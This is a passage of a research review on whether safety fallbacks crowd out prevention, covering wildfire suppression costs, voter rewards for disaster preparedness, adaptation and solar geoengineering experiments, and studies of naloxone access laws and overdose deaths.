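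They used public records requests to collect records of firefighting costs from six federal and state agencies, and combined these with data on 18 million homes in the western United States. Where a fire starts is partly chance, and they used this variation to measure how much more the agencies spent when homes were in a fire's way. They then estimated how much the government should expect to spend on protecting each home in future.

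Most of the money spent on fighting wildfires appears to go to protecting homes. *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2023) finds that in the most dangerous places, the expected future cost of this protection exceeds 20% of the home's value, so the owner of a $300,000 house would in effect receive over $60,000 in free protection. According to NBER's summary, *Building in Wildland-Urban Interface Areas Boosts Wildfire Costs* (2020), the subsidy was as high as 36% for about 11,000 homes in the riskiest and most thinly settled areas. It averaged about 0.8% in safer and more densely built areas.

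Each house in a sparsely built area is very expensive to protect, because fighting a fire that threatens several thousand homes costs only a little more than fighting one that threatens a few dozen. But owners pay nothing extra for building far apart.

Baylis and Boomhower estimate that the subsidy led to about 84,000 additional homes in areas of high fire risk, an increase of 2.5%. They combined the size of the subsidy with existing estimates of how building responds to prices, because every part of the country has public firefighting and they had no area without it for comparison. By their estimate, the great majority of homes in high-risk areas would be there without the subsidy, though the effect is larger in the riskiest places. They also suggest that free protection makes owners less likely to clear brush or choose fire-resistant materials, but their data on firefighting costs can't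 confirm this.

Baylis and Boomhower propose a fee on new buildings that reflects the cost of protecting them from wildfire. Firefighters would still defend houses, but the people who take the risk would pay for that protection. The federal government could not easily achieve the same result through planning rules, because local governments control what people build.

### Do voters reward prevention?

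Politicians may neglect disaster prevention because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using federal disaster spending, disaster damage and election results from more than 3,000 counties, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself across elections, so a county that always has floods or always votes Republican could not distort the results. They also controlled for changes that affected the whole country.

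The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points to its vote share, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on what Healy and Malhotra call preparedness had no measurable effect on the vote. Relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes, but grants to local governments for work such as removing debris did not.

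Healy and Malhotra's "preparedness" spending is mostly prevention, if the failure to be prevented is a flooded town or a ruined harvest. It includes flood-control works, protection against beach erosion and grants for reducing future damage, but also some response capacity, such as firefighter training and emergency planning. When they separated the two, only the preventive spending clearly reduced later damage. But their measure of damage covers only property and crops, so it would miss any lives that better-trained crews saved.

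### Where the figure of $15 per dollar comes from

Healy and Malhotra also produced the much-repeated estimate that each dollar of preparedness spending avoids about $15 of damage. They first compared damage in each county with federal spending there in the two previous election cycles. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with a 0.105% fall in later damage. Total damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so a fall of that size was worth $49.4 million, while a 1% increase in spending cost $6.7 million. This initial calculation gives $7.37 of damage avoided for each dollar spent.

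That covers only one election cycle, and a levee lasts much longer. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that the works lose 6% of their value each year. Over a four-year cycle, these come to about 17% and 26%, so the benefit in each cycle is worth the previous cycle's benefit divided by 1.17 × 1.26. Adding up all future cycles gives

7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.

The standard error on the 0.105% implies a wide 95% confidence interval for the final figure, roughly $3 to $27. The spending very probably paid for itself, but a government should not count on getting $15 back for every dollar. The estimate is also an average, and with diminishing returns the next dollar will achieve less.

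### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Later researchers asked people directly and mostly got a different answer.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median answer gave $48 million to preparation. In one experiment, they told some people that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who weren't told this gave an average of $44 million to preparation, and those who were told gave about $5 million more.

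In a second experiment, people rated their support for a dam that would save a town $20 million in a flood. Average support was 63 on a scale that went up to 100 when the dam cost $14 million, and only about 5 points higher when it cost $2 million. People who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparation than anyone else. This is some evidence against risk salience, at least the kind that comes from personal experience.

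Bechtel and Mannino presented their results as explaining why the public resists spending on preparation, but Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, read the same 48% as strong support. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparation between 1985 and 2010, so an almost even split would be an enormous change. The reading by Gilens and colleagues is more convincing, because the policy question is whether voters would accept more prevention than they get now.

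Legislators seem to misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran a survey experiment with state legislators and the public. When they told members of the public what their state spent on preparation and relief, people on average wanted about six times as much for each. Legislators were more willing to spend on relief than on preparation, and they wrongly believed that their constituents preferred relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

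Gilens and colleagues then ran their own surveys of 2,932 adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. People still preferred prevention after reading arguments for the other side, and the preference was still strong in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds.

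They also asked people how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or more relief, and others had refused. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

People may not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at election results. They found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which a state legislature had asked voters to approve spending on disaster prevention. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average, so the safest conclusion is that voters approve prevention spending about as often as other measures.

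The wording of the surveys may have increased support for prevention. The researchers defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which sounds better than reducing the damage from a hurricane that will come anyway. Their definition also includes warning systems and training for emergency crews, which are response capacity. The surveys therefore compare spending before a disaster with spending after it, and don't show whether people would rather pay for a levee or a better rescue service.

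### Why good intentions do not turn into votes

The election results and the surveys can both be accurate, because voters may want prevention but not know when they are getting it. Relief follows an event that has been in the news for days and often comes as a payment to the voter, while few people hear about a levee that held. Everyone who took the survey about the governor learned exactly what the governor had done, but hardly any voters know that in a real election.

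Healy and Malhotra tested one version of this explanation and it failed, because voters did not reward large prevention projects more than small ones. But they had no data on news coverage, and a large project can still go unnoticed. They also found weak evidence that publicity helps. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for prevention and involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the counties with these communities than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. Other differences between the counties could explain this.

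A catastrophe can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Supporters cited Katrina in their official argument. Even Los Angeles, which would gain little from most of the work, voted heavily in favour. The effect faded quickly in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The survey questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain the drop.

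A politician has the same incentive whether voters dislike prevention or merely fail to notice it, but the remedy is different. A politician can gain by telling voters about prevention they have failed to notice, whereas a government would have to act against their wishes if they disliked it.

### Separate budgets and the 2027 deadline

These voters gave politicians a reason to spend on relief, but relief did not take money from prevention the way firefighting did. In Healy and Malhotra's figures, federal relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $34.50 before the 2000 election. Over the same period, spending on preparedness, excluding grants to fire departments, rose from $1.41 to $1.59. It then fell to $0.53 before the 2004 election, but Healy and Malhotra attribute this to the government's new focus on terrorism.

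The most likely reason for the difference is how Congress paid. After a hurricane or flood, states could claim federal disaster funds, so the response did not use up money for building levees. Before 2018, the Forest Service had to pay for a bad fire season out of the same limited budget as its prevention work. Fires and floods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of funding. But this explanation fits what happened inside the Forest Service, where other programmes lost money as spending on firefighting grew.

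The reserve fund that separated response spending from prevention spending expires at the end of the 2027 fiscal year, in September 2027. If Congress doesn't renew or replace it, a bad fire season will again threaten the rest of the Forest Service's work.

President Trump has proposed a more complete separation, which would move all the Forest Service's firefighting money to the Interior Department. The Forest Service could then no longer take money from its other programmes to pay for firefighting. But the officials who fight fires would also have less say over the work that prevents them. In May 2026, a House subcommittee approved a spending bill that keeps the two existing agencies in charge of wildfires (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026).

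The same budget request would cut the National Forest System account by 24% and abolish the restoration programme that removes flammable vegetation, according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The request would also more than quadruple the budget line that pays for timber sales. A separate firefighting fund can keep a bad fire season from using up the money for prevention, but the government can still choose to spend less on prevention.

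## Climate policy: does a fallback weaken support for cutting emissions?

Firefighting took money from the Forest Service's other work, including some prevention, because they shared a budget. A fallback could also weaken prevention without taking any money from it, if people who feel protected care less about whether the failure happens. Climate researchers have tested this in experiments with thousands of people.

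In climate policy, mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Adaptation means coping with a warmer climate, for example by building sea walls or planting drought-resistant crops. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, most likely with tiny particles that aircraft would spread high in the atmosphere. If the failure is dangerous warming, mitigation is prevention and adaptation is response. Solar geoengineering also counts as response, because it would offset some of the warming but leave the greenhouse gases in the air.

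Nobody has used solar geoengineering on a large scale, but it's a tempting fallback. *Facts and Myths*, a review by SRM360, which publishes information on the technology, notes that it would be cheap compared with large emissions cuts. Reflecting an extra 1% of sunlight would cool the planet by about 1°C. But the cooling would be short-lived, while carbon dioxide stays in the environment for centuries. Countries that kept emitting would need more and more geoengineering, and temperatures would rise rapidly if they suddenly stopped using it. It also wouldn't stop the oceans from becoming more acidic.

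A person who loses interest in cutting emissions after hearing about sea walls is showing risk compensation, although climate writers usually call the worry about such fallbacks "moral hazard". Hearing about sea walls could also increase risk salience by reminding people that the sea is rising.

### Experiments on adaptation

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested whether learning about adaptation lowers support for cutting emissions (risk compensation) or raises it by making the danger more salient (risk salience). People read one of three versions of a news article, which described an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise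 the technology than moderates who read the other versions. This suggests risk salience, but the effect appeared only among moderates and didn't recur in a second experiment. Neither experiment showed any sign of risk compensation.

Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, showed 2,000 Americans an imaginary newspaper article about a proposed gasoline tax. The control group read that failing to cut emissions could be catastrophic. The other groups read about what adaptation might cost, and their support for the tax was slightly higher, especially when the costs were specific. This makes sense, because prevention looks like better value when adaptation is expensive. But reading about high costs is unlikely to reassure people, so the result may not apply to those who hear that adaptation will be cheap and effective.

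In a larger test, *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other*, Urban, Vačkářová and Badura (2020) ran five experiments in four countries with a total of 4,800 people. They found no evidence that attention to adaptation reduced support for mitigation, or the reverse. In two of the five experiments, people who had first considered adaptation were more favourable to mitigation, according to Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*.

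Byfuglien and colleagues then studied people who would have to do much of the work themselves. They divided 513 Norwegian farmers who grow vegetables and similar crops into three groups. Two groups each watched a 90-second video about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One video presented cover crops as a way to make a farm more resilient to climate change, and the other as a way to reduce agriculture's contribution to it. The third group saw no video. The farmers then rated their support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions.

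Of those who answered, 75% supported the agreement after the adaptation video, 66% after the mitigation video and 54% with no video. The adaptation video also left farmers more concerned about climate change in their own area, as risk salience predicts. But the effect was smaller than the percentages make it look, because average support rose by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects of the two videos did not differ significantly, so some of the increase may have come from watching any video about farming and the climate. Most of the change was among farmers who already leaned towards the agreement.

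In the survey, 49% of the farmers said they intended to apply for a government subsidy for cover crops that year. Official records showed that only about 16% applied, and the videos made almost no difference to that rate. A change in stated support may therefore mean little for actual emissions.

Talking about adaptation may still have a political downside. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2026) conclude in *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* that presenting adaptation as a response to extreme weather could bring Republicans into an American climate coalition. They also warn that this could draw attention away from the longer-term consequences of climate change, which matter more to Democrats. Even if voters' opinions about emissions don't change, politicians might spend their time on flood defences instead of cutting emissions.

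### Experiments on solar geoengineering

In some early experiments, people who learned about geoengineering became less supportive of cutting emissions, while in others they became more supportive or did not change. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, attribute some of the disagreement to differences in method. Participants often knew that the study was about climate change, which can affect who takes part and how they answer. Some studies measured only stated opinions. Others could not separate the effect of reading about geoengineering from that of reading anything about the climate.

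Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo designed an experiment with 2,284 Americans to avoid these problems. Everyone read three short texts. Two, about abortion and gene editing, helped hide the purpose of the study. The third was about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts. They could then keep the money or give it to one of three charitable funds, including one for climate change. They also saw links to real petitions and answered questions about a carbon tax and their own plans to reduce emissions.

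| Text | Gave to the climate fund | Clicked the climate petition | Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | 15.4% | 15.3% | 3.71 | 3.25 |
| Ordinary emissions cuts | 14.3% | 16.2% | 3.81 | 3.45 |
| Racism | 14.8% | 15.8% | 3.80 | 3.29 |

Compared with reading about racism, reading about geoengineering had no statistically significant effect on any measure. Because a study that is too small can miss a real effect, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. They ruled out a change of more than five percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate fund. Only about 15% gave, so a fall of five points would be a third of the donors. The margin of error on their estimate allows a tighter limit of about three points, or a fifth of the donors. A large effect is therefore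 unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

People who read about geoengineering reported weaker intentions to cut their own emissions than people who read about ordinary emissions cuts. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this gap is larger than chance would usually produce, though chance is a more plausible explanation when several measures are compared. People who read the text on racism scored about the same as those who read about geoengineering. So if the gap is real, reading about ordinary emissions cuts probably strengthened people's intentions, while reading about geoengineering did not. News coverage of geoengineering could then do some harm by replacing coverage of emissions cuts, even if it persuades nobody that cuts are unnecessary. However, people who read about geoengineering did not donate less than those who read about emissions cuts.

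A more recent study of 2,509 Americans, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), also found little effect on average. Giving some participants balanced information about solar geoengineering did not change overall support for cutting emissions, and may have increased it among people who were less supportive at the start. Those who received the information tended to see climate change as a harder problem, and one that could not be solved without cutting emissions.

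Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested real behaviour on a much larger scale. They ran Facebook advertisements for a big American environmental group, which drew about 340,000 views. Some advertisements presented geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy, and others mentioned only clean technology. Both attracted about the same number of "likes" and newsletter subscriptions. Only extreme messages or messengers made a difference. But a "like" takes almost no effort, and people may click on an advertisement because geoengineering interests them, so clicks are a rough measure of support for cutting emissions.

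How geoengineering is described seems to affect support for cutting emissions more than whether people hear about it at all. SRM360's *Does it undermine emissions cuts?* describes an experiment in which support for emissions cuts fell when people read that geoengineering was a "great solution" that left little else to do. Support did not fall when they read a neutral description that presented geoengineering as an addition to emissions cuts, with risks of its own. It also fell when they read that geoengineering was disastrous, so frightening people about a fallback does not reliably make them work harder on prevention.

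Most of the reassuring results come from researchers who took care to write balanced texts. A company or politician who wants to delay emissions cuts has no reason to do the same.

### How a collective-risk game works

Reading an article about a fallback is very different from having one. In a collective-risk game, players spend real money to avoid a shared disaster, and researchers can give some groups a fallback and compare them with groups that have none. The game also shares a basic difficulty with climate policy, because everyone benefits from prevention but each player pays for their own share.

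*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) describes a game played in groups of four. In the simplest version, each player starts with 50 tokens and decides how many to put into a group account. The rest stay in the player's own account, where a disaster threatens to destroy them. Each token in the group account protects 1% of what every player has left, so 100 tokens protect everything.

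If all four players contribute 25, they reach 100 and each keeps 25. But a player who contributes nothing while the others give 25 each will keep 75% of 50, or 37.5, and the others will end up with less than 19 each. Players who care only about their own tokens will therefore each contribute 10. The group account then holds 40, and each player keeps 40% of their remaining 40 tokens, or 16, instead of the 25 they would have kept by cooperating.

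Some groups also had a form of geoengineering. If the group account fell short of 100, any player could use it for free, and the result applied to everyone. If it worked, all the players kept what was in their own accounts, and if it failed, they lost it all. The players knew the chance of success before deciding how much to contribute. The results below include rounds in which some players started with more tokens than others.

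| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Players who used the technology when their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 78 | 8% | – |
| 90% | 65 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% | 7% |

When the technology was risky, players contributed significantly more than they did without it. The most likely reason is that they feared another player would use it, and reaching 100 tokens removed that danger. At even odds, only 15% of players used the technology, but one was enough to put the whole group at risk. If the four players decide independently, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%.

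Contributions fell when the technology was 90% reliable, though the fall was not statistically significant for groups as a whole. Within the game, relying on the technology instead of contributing would have been efficient. Players who contribute nothing and use the technology keep 50 tokens nine times out of ten, for an average of 45, while full cooperation leaves them with 25. On average, players contributed more to prevention than was worthwhile.

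An earlier game gave a similar result, although the technology in it could not fail. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) put 120 students into groups of three and gave each student 100 units of money per round. After five rounds, some groups could also use geoengineering. Each player in those groups chose a level, and the highest level chosen applied to the whole group, although too much was harmful. Contributions averaged about 48 units in the first five rounds. After that, they averaged 41 in the groups with geoengineering and 33 in the others. Geoengineering therefore slowed the decline in cooperation that is usual in such games, but did not raise cooperation above its starting level. On average, groups used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, so here too players had reason to fear what someone else might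 do.

Most forms of response, such as a new hospital or sea wall, give people no reason to fear their neighbours, so these two games are a poor guide to what happens when a fallback is safe.

### When leaders expect others to slacken

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, ran a game in which the geoengineering technology could fail but could not do harm. In each group, one player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use it, and the others, the "citizens", decided how much to contribute to mitigation.

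The citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers feared moral hazard. They expected citizens to contribute less if they used the technology, so they did not use it, and everyone ended up worse off.

In this experiment, the policymakers gave up a useful fallback to protect prevention that was not in danger, which supports one version of the complaint that leaders neglect response. They misjudged the citizens, much as American state legislators misjudged what voters wanted from disaster policy. Japanese officials made a related mistake when they resisted larger evacuation zones before the Fukushima accident, but they worried that the public would become too anxious rather than too relaxed.

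The game is a limited guide to real geoengineering. Its technology was harmless, so withholding it brought only losses. A government deciding whether to spread particles through the atmosphere has many reasons for caution besides the fear that voters will lose interest in cutting emissions.

### Governments and companies with an interest in delay

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that ordinary people don't set climate policy. Olaf Corry, who studies the international politics of geoengineering, raised it in an online discussion of the paper by Antoan and colleagues. They had concluded that fears of moral hazard should not discourage research, as long as the public hears realistic messages. Corry replied that governments and other elites will decide how to use geoengineering, and that a large majority of Americans already want faster emissions cuts but aren't getting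 them. Fossil fuel companies, which have expensive equipment to protect and well-connected lobbyists, could use the prospect of geoengineering to justify delay even if it changed no voter's mind.

Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook experiments with Christine Merk, largely agrees. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024), Wagner said public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". In an earlier brief, *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner called the crowding out of mitigation "clearly real" and predicted that vested interests would exploit geoengineering, but still supported geoengineering research.

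In economic theory, governments also have a motive to favour adaptation over cutting emissions. A country gets nearly all the benefit of a sea wall it builds, but it shares the benefit of cutting its emissions with the whole world. A rich country with good defences therefore has less reason to cut emissions, even though its emissions still harm countries that cannot afford such defences. Schwirplies (2015) reviews theoretical work in which better adaptation can raise global emissions. But the review also describes an argument that paying for adaptation in developing countries could make climate agreements seem fairer and so encourage those countries to cooperate. The effect may depend on whose adaptation improves and who pays for it.

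Adaptation may also be easier for politicians to promote. In the preprint *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies*, Europeans favoured both mitigation and adaptation as goals but supported specific adaptation measures slightly more than mitigation ones. Their opinions on mitigation depended mainly on its visible costs and on political conflict, while opinions on adaptation depended mainly on whether they thought it would work.

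There is little good evidence about what governments and companies have actually done. Lee, Yang and Blok, in *Does mitigation shape adaptation?*, found that European cities with stronger mitigation policies also tended to have stronger adaptation policies, after accounting for local climate risks and national rules. Cities therefore probably don't simply trade one for the other. But cities with more money or greener voters may do more of both, which could hide some crowding out.

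National and global figures are even harder to interpret. Environmentalists once feared that adaptation would undermine mitigation, but governments now accept adaptation as a normal part of climate policy. According to SRM360, global carbon dioxide emissions rose by 14% in the nine years before the 2015 Paris Agreement and by 3% in the nine years after it. Accepting adaptation did not prevent this slowdown, but nobody can observe how fast emissions would have changed if governments had not accepted it. The share of climate finance that goes to adaptation is just as hard to interpret, because that money might not otherwise have paid for emissions cuts.

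SRM360 traced the funding for geoengineering work and found none from fossil fuel interests, although it could not identify the source of about $1 million, less than 1% of the total. Fossil fuel companies could still cite geoengineering as a reason to delay cutting emissions, even without funding any research. SRM360 warns that people with an interest in fossil fuels might exaggerate what the technology can do.

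Weak prevention can also lead to interest in a fallback. Gunderson (2020), in *The Political Economy of Geoengineering as Plan B*, argues that geoengineering will gain support because emissions cuts are expensive in the short term and do not serve powerful interests. If so, a country might cut emissions slowly and fund geoengineering for the same reason, and an observer could easily mistake the fallback for the cause of the slow cuts.

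Others think the economics of energy has already reduced the danger. Mike MacCracken, a climate researcher, argued in the discussion with Corry that solar and wind power are now so cheap that countries are unlikely to return to coal and oil. Corry answered that price is only one influence on a transition. Companies have already paid for fossil fuel infrastructure, oil and gas still bring high short-term profits, and renewable energy needs a large upfront investment. Cheap renewable power makes it harder to use geoengineering as an excuse for delaying emissions cuts, but these companies still have financial reasons to delay.

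Some adaptation can avoid the conflict by also reducing emissions. The law article *Adaptation as mitigation* (2025) argues that many adaptation projects should do this, particularly after wildfires and hurricanes, when communities spend heavily on recovery. Norway's cover crops are a small example, because they protect soil and store carbon in it. Solar geoengineering cannot avoid the conflict this way, because it does not reduce emissions.

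Douglas MacMartin, who also took part in the discussion, objected on moral grounds to refusing to study geoengineering in order to protect emissions cuts. MacMartin argued that this refusal assumes rich people will cut emissions only after watching enough poor people die. Corry replied that rich people already watch others die of poverty without doing much about it, and wanted to discuss how to conduct the research without weakening efforts to cut emissions. Governments could adopt binding emissions limits before funding a large research programme. Lawmakers could still repeal the limits, but they would have to do so openly rather than let emissions cuts slip while promising that geoengineering would make up the difference.

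## Naloxone and seat belts: measured behaviour after protection improves

Most of the climate experiments measured opinions, or choices about small sums of money. Records of drug overdoses and car crashes show how people behave when their own lives are at risk.

Opioids such as heroin and fentanyl can slow a person's breathing until it stops. *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) explains that naloxone reverses this, usually within two or three minutes, by taking the opioid's place at the same receptors in the nervous system. If the failure is an overdose, naloxone is purely a response, because it does nothing until the overdose has begun. American regulators approved it in 1971, but for decades only the patient named on a doctor's prescription could get it, so people could not obtain it to use on a friend. By mid-2017 every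 state had made it easier to obtain. Some politicians objected, including Governor Paul LePage of Maine, who vetoed a bill to widen access, arguing that it would encourage drug use.

### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

Economists say riskier behaviour "offsets" a safety measure when it reduces the measure's benefit. Suppose a city has 100 overdose deaths a year, and naloxone cuts the risk of dying from each use of opioids by 20%. If nobody's behaviour changes, deaths fall to 80 and there is no offset. If people use opioids 10% more often, deaths fall only to 88, a partial offset. If they use opioids 25% more often, deaths return to 100, a full offset. With any larger increase, more people die than would have died without naloxone.

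If protection cuts the risk per use by a share *s*, use has to rise by *s*/(1−*s*) to cancel the benefit. If naloxone halved the risk per use, for example, people would have to use opioids twice as often to cancel the benefit. The better the protection, the more behaviour has to change to cancel it, so evidence that people take somewhat more risk does not show that a safety measure has failed.

### A study that found no fall in deaths

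*The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) provides the best-known evidence for a full offset. States changed their naloxone laws at different times, so the paper compares what happened in states that had let people get naloxone for someone else, or let pharmacies supply it without an individual prescription, with what happened in states that had not yet done so. This removes the effects of national trends and of lasting differences between states. The paper also controls for other opioid laws and lets each state have its own trend. The method still assumes that the states would have followed similar paths without the new laws.

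The study used data from 2010 to 2015 and focused on urban areas. After the naloxone laws took effect, opioid-related emergency room visits rose by 15% and arrests for possessing opioids by 17%. Opioid-related theft rose by 30%, though that was only about 0.4 extra thefts a month per million residents. Deaths did not change overall. If emergency visits are a fair measure of overdoses, naloxone made each overdose about 13% less deadly, but extra overdoses cancelled the whole benefit.

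In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14%, which would more than offset the protection from naloxone. The estimates for other regions were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The regional results also depend heavily on single states. The increase in the Midwest is no longer statistically significant if Michigan is excluded, and excluding New York turns the apparent fall in the Northeast into a significant increase, larger than the one in the Midwest. Deaths tended to rise where drug treatment was scarce and fall where it was easier to get, but these estimates were imprecise too.

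Doleac and Mukherjee call the effect moral hazard, but risk compensation is the better term, because a person who takes a larger dose cannot pass the risk of death to anyone else. They acknowledge that they could not separate this effect from that of survival. People whom naloxone saves can go on to use drugs, visit hospitals and steal, so all three can increase even if nobody becomes more reckless.

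Critics made a similar point about the emergency visits, according to the health journalist Jan Greene. They argued that more visits were to be expected because people are supposed to go to hospital after receiving naloxone. Doleac and Mukherjee had considered whether bystanders calling ambulances more often might explain the increase, but reasoned that deaths should then have fallen.

In 2022 Doleac and Mukherjee published the final version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, which has the same main findings but a milder conclusion. They call naloxone's role in reducing harm "clear and important" and say that naloxone may do little to lower total deaths without other measures.

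### Studies that found fewer deaths

In *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2019), Rees, Sabia and colleagues found that naloxone laws were associated with 9–10% fewer opioid deaths in data for 1999 to 2014. States that adopted the laws before 2011 seemed to account for most of the fall. In their 2017 working paper, they estimated a 13% fall where the law also removed criminal penalties for possessing naloxone without a prescription. They found little evidence that the laws increased misuse of prescription painkillers.

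Abouk and colleagues found a much larger effect for laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone directly. According to RAND's *Allowing Pharmacists to Directly Dispense Opioid Antidote Can Sharply Cut Opioid Overdose* (2019), deaths fell by an average of 27% in the second year after such a law and 34% in later years. Weaker laws had little effect. The American Hospital Association's summary, *Study* (2019), adds that non-fatal opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15%, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Doleac and Mukherjee reported an almost identical rise and took it as a sign of riskier drug use. But deaths fell sharply in Abouk and colleagues' results, so even if drug use did become riskier, it only partly offset the benefit of naloxone.

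### Why the results differ

These researchers counted different laws. Rees and colleagues included laws that only protected people from prosecution or lawsuits for giving or prescribing naloxone. Doleac and Mukherjee counted only laws that widened access, though some of these still required a doctor to write a prescription. Abouk and colleagues looked separately at laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone directly. If only the strongest laws put much naloxone into people's hands, averaging them with weaker ones will hide their effect.

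The date of the law also matters. Until February 2016, nearly all naloxone in pharmacies was an injection that took some training to use. Then Narcan, a nasal spray anyone can use, came on the market. Peet and colleagues find that before Narcan, laws allowing direct supply led pharmacies to dispense only about 1.4 more prescriptions per 100,000 residents each quarter. After Narcan arrived, the states that already had these laws dispensed about 9 more. The laws had no significant average effect on deaths before Narcan. In states that adopted them afterwards, deaths from heroin and prescription opioids fell by about 0.6 per 100,000 residents each quarter.

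Doleac and Mukherjee's data stop at the end of 2015, just before Narcan went on sale. They may therefore be right that the early laws saved few lives, but we can infer little from this about naloxone now. The timing also makes their evidence of riskier behaviour less convincing, because so little extra naloxone is unlikely to have caused a 15% jump in emergency visits. Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, made a similar objection in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018), pointing out that a new law doesn't immediately give everyone access. However, pharmacy figures leave out the kits that community groups hand out, which could be numerous. Baltimore's programme grew from about 500 kits a year to more than 9,000 in 2016.

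Narcan cannot explain why Rees and colleagues found fewer deaths, since their data end in 2014. The early laws may have looked more successful than later ones partly because most states passed their laws in 2014 or later, as fentanyl was spreading through the drug supply. Fentanyl is 10 to 20 times as strong as heroin, and a single dose of naloxone is often too little to reverse an overdose. Rising deaths may also have prompted states to pass the laws, which would make the laws look harmful even if they saved lives.

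*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that after states adopted naloxone laws, overdose deaths rose by about 1,340 per 300 million people, and deaths involving synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose by almost the same number. Deaths involving cocaine rose by about 560. Naloxone has no effect on cocaine, so a change in the drug supply is a more likely cause than people relying on naloxone. A university thesis, *On Your Side?*, used methods similar to those of Rees and colleagues and found fewer deaths in states that adopted the laws early but more in states that adopted them later. This pattern is consistent with fentanyl distorting the later results.

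Peet and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by counting fentanyl deaths separately, and found that the laws did not reduce those deaths even after Narcan arrived. But when fentanyl replaces heroin in a state, deaths move from the heroin category to the fentanyl category. Some of the fall they found in other opioid deaths could therefore come from fentanyl spreading faster in the states with new laws. Their results are good evidence that easy-to-use naloxone saves lives, but exactly how many is uncertain.

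### Checking the data and asking drug users

In the most recent re-analysis, *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) reports that Doleac and Mukherjee used wrong dates for some laws and invalid statistical tests. After correcting these and other problems, Alexeev found that naloxone laws did not increase opioid-related emergency admissions. In Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*, Alexeev said that 15 states lacked hospital data for some quarters and that the original arrest results could not be reproduced. Filter's coverage favours wider access to naloxone, but the data problems are specific enough for other researchers to check. Together, these problems seriously weaken the main evidence for a full offset.

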